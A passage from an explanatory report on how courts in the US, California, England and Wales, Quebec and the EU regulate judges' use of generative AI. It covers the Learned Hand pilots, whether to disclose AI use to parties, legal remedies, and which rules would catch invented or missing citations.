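The US federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. Robert Conrad, the director of their administrative office, described it that October in a letter to Senator Grassley, who had asked about the two withdrawn rulings. The guidance allows courts to use and experiment with AI, but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. It recommends that users independently verify AI output and consider whether to disclose its use.

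Permanent rules are proving difficult to write. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (November 2026) reports concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Officials were moving towards shelving the project. Judges can also consult a guide by four judges and a professor, announced in eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026). The guide is based on the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct but is not an official rule.

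Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, adopted in 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors. The rule covers court staff in all their work, but it covers judges only outside their role in deciding cases. A separate state standard covers that role, but it is advisory.

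Most of California's 58 superior courts (its trial courts) have decided to allow generative AI, according to Law360's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026). Mihalovich and Johnson's *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* reports that the policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. Under those policies, a court arguably does not have to disclose that a model drafted a ten-page order if a clerk rewrote one paragraph.

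### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) regulates the AI system as well as the person using it. It classes a system as high-risk if the developer intends it to help a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to a particular case. This covers tools for courts and for some alternatives to court, such as arbitration, but not a lawyer's own research tool.

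Purely administrative systems, such as one that removes names from judgments before publication, fall outside the category. A system is also exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The developer must document why this exemption applies and cannot use it if the system profiles people.

The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching and translating files as examples of preparatory work. Finding every page that mentions a roof hatch would probably count as preparatory. Listing the precedents that govern Mr Amin's claim looks more like researching the law, the activity described in the high-risk category. A developer might call that list preparatory too, even though omitting a precedent can change the outcome of the case.

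The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, test its accuracy, make it log events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The court must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A public court must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

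The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A court buying a system therefore needs to check the date in the amended Act. A duty to give staff a basic understanding of AI began in February 2025.

The table compares the four sets of rules that give the most detail.

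| Rules | What a model may do | Who checks | What the parties learn | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Summaries, chronologies and administration, but not judicial reasoning | The responsible judge | Usually nothing | No duty in the 2025 guidance |
| Quebec | Descriptive and language tasks, but not legal reasoning or drafting reasons | The judge, at the original source | No duty to tell them | Optional trace of the judge's own thinking |
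| California | Each court decides | The user, taking reasonable steps | In Los Angeles and Riverside, only if AI wrote the whole document | No duty in the state rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Help with research and applying the law, under conditions | Trained people assigned by the court | That the system is helping to make a decision about them | Automatic logs, for at least six months |

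### The Learned Hand pilots

Learned Hand, a US company, sells a tool for judges that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two of California's largest courts began testing it in early 2026. Mihalovich and Johnson obtained contracts and emails about the pilots and published their findings in May.

| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
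| Main tasks | Research, summaries of motions and help with draft tentative rulings | Research memos for judges |
| Tentative rulings | Yes | No |

A tentative ruling is a proposed decision that a California judge may issue before a hearing. It gives the parties a chance to point out errors before the decision is final, a chance the parties in the two withdrawn federal rulings did not have. That protection is much weaker for someone without a lawyer, who may not notice that the ruling has misread a precedent.

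Neither court would tell the reporters whether the people suing knew the tool was being tested on their cases. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said the court tests it only on motions it has already decided and is months or years away from using such a tool. But the contract allows tests on live cases. It also permits use on criminal motions to exclude evidence or to challenge a conviction after trial.

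Some judges heard at a lunch that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias. The court and the company deny any such plan. One judge feared that colleagues would get "stuck to that initial analysis" if a model proposed the first answer. This anchoring effect would matter most in petitions from prisoners who do not yet have a lawyer to argue against the draft.

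Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, argues that courts need such tools to handle growing backlogs. He accepts that his system may be biased, but says "we can test it", which is harder to do with a human judge. Counterfactual pairs support his point about testing. But the company had not yet published its results, and outsiders need to see them before the tests can reassure anyone.

The courts also gave little detail about their standards for success. Los Angeles plans quarterly reviews and expects the tool to meet the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Riverside had no set criteria for expanding its use. In their trial on Los Angeles debt cases, Worledge and colleagues reported how many defects reviewers caught with and without a tool. The court could ask for the same figures for this tool, using motions it has already decided, before a judge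 relies on it in a live case.

### Whether to tell the parties

The best practical reason for courts to disclose their use of a language model is that opposing lawyers find errors that a judge's chambers miss. Lawyers found the errors in both withdrawn US rulings, but those in New Jersey took 22 days, and a losing party in an American civil case often has only 30 days to appeal. If the court disclosed that a model had prepared the research, that party would know to look up the citations first.

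Disclosure also matters for the right to a fair hearing, because someone who does not know that a court used AI cannot argue that its use made the hearing unfair. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) notes that people charged with an offence in Canada have a right to an independent and impartial tribunal, and questions whether an opaque system should have any part in it.

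One argument against requiring courts to disclose their use of language models is that courts do not normally reveal which clerk wrote a memo or which database the judge searched, and the judge is responsible for the result in any case. A party can check every citation in a judgment without knowing where it came from. A notice might also encourage losing parties to attack sound rulings and lead judges to avoid a tool that would have improved their work. If courts had to disclose every use, including spelling correction, notices would soon appear on nearly every judgment and readers would ignore them.

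These objections are stronger against a general label such as "This court uses AI", which gives a party almost no information, than against a specific one such as "A model suggested the authorities in part 3, and a clerk read each of them". The specific label shows a party which part to check and makes someone responsible for having checked it. Courts could require such a label when a model has contributed to legal research, the account of the evidence or the reasons, and exempt administrative and spelling tools.

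Disclosure alone would not catch the most common failure, which is that nobody tells the judge a language model was used. The New Jersey intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone, so the judge would have had nothing to disclose.

The English guidance says that lawyers who use AI responsibly usually need not mention it. But Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommends a declaration when someone uses AI to prepare a witness statement or expert report. The difference makes sense because anyone can check a legal argument against the published law, but a witness statement may be the only record of what the witness remembers, and a model could change that account by smoothing the wording.

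### Suing the judge, appealing or complaining

In the United States, a person who believes that a judge let AI decide a case probably cannot sue the judge. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports the August 2026 decision in *Phillips v. Parlade*. Mr Phillips claimed that a Nevada state judge had handed the whole decision to AI. He argued that the order was therefore not the act of a judge, and that the judge had acted outside her jurisdiction.

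The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they had no jurisdiction at all. A court decides whether an act is judicial by asking whether judges normally do it, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a pending case and whether the judge was acting officially. Issuing a ruling in a pending case meets that test. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it.

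A party's usual remedy is to appeal or to ask the same court to reconsider. The party has to prove only that the ruling contains an error serious enough to matter, not that anyone used AI. This works well when the judge overlooked a binding precedent, but less well when the ruling is legally defensible and no human judge considered the case, because the judgment may show no sign that a judge was not involved.

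Courts do not always overturn a ruling that cites invented authorities. The High Court in Andhra Pradesh let an order stand because its legal principles were right. But according to Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026), a Quebec court annulled a private arbitrator's award because the nonexistent cases, which AI had probably generated, were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. Different rules apply to arbitrators and judges, but the two cases suggest that an appeal court could sensibly ask whether the decision still stands without the false authorities.

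A person can also complain to the body that disciplines judges. That body may investigate whether a judge delegated a decision or misled the parties, and it may be able to get records that a party cannot. But in the United States these bodies generally do not review whether a ruling was legally correct. A successful complaint does not normally change the result, so someone who wants a different one still has to appeal before the deadline.

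### Which errors the rules would catch

The next table shows how the main rules apply to four errors if people follow them. The entries are judgements rather than measured results.

| Rule | Invented case | Real case misdescribed | Reason missing from a summary | Precedent missing from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each statement at its source (Quebec) | Yes | Usually | Only if the judge reads the whole source | No |
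| Read the underlying documents (England and Wales) | Only if that includes the cited cases | Only if that includes the cited cases | Yes | No |
| Do not use AI for legal reasoning (Quebec) | Only if AI would have caused it | Only if AI would have caused it | No, because summaries are allowed | Only if AI would have made the list |
| Disclose documents written entirely by AI (Los Angeles and Riverside) | No | No | No | No |
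| Keep automatic logs (EU) | No, but they help to trace it | No, but they help to trace it | No, but they help to trace it | No, but they help to trace it |

A ban on AI works only if everyone obeys it, and Judge Neals's ban did not stop his intern from using it. A duty to check the draft against its sources works whether or not anyone admits to using AI, as long as the check covers the evidence as well as the cited law.

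Rules for the parties can help in the same way. In England and Wales, the immigration and asylum tribunal found a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in 2025, and its claim form now requires a statement of truth from the lawyer, according to Chambers' *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia asks the parties for the full text of the decisions they cite, National Magazine reports. Anyone who has to find the full text of an invented case will usually discover that it does not exist, so his rule can expose invented cases without anyone having to admit to using AI. It also gives the judge the real cases, though the judge still has to read them. The rule can fail, however. When the court in *Mata v. Avianca* ordered the lawyers to produce the cases they had cited, they filed opinions that ChatGPT had invented.

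Bias needs a different kind of rule, one that places the duty on whoever develops or approves the tool. The English guidance tells judges to watch for bias and to consult the *Equal Treatment Bench Book*, their handbook on fair treatment, but a judge who sees a single answer can't run a test on counterfactual pairs. The EU's duties on developers and the English steering group's review are therefore better suited to the problem than any instruction to an individual judge.

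No rule in the table would reveal that a precedent is missing from a list. Quebec's ban could stop a judge from relying on a list made by AI, but it would not help if someone ignored the ban or if a person had made the list. The English guidance and the Quebec guidelines both focus on verifying a model's output, and neither includes an instruction to search separately for authority the model left out. A judge in Westmark whose list omits *Hale* could verify every case on it, record the prompt and disclose the tool, and still decide the case against binding law. A court could address this by adding one sentence to its rules that requires a person to search for contrary authority before the judge signs the decision.
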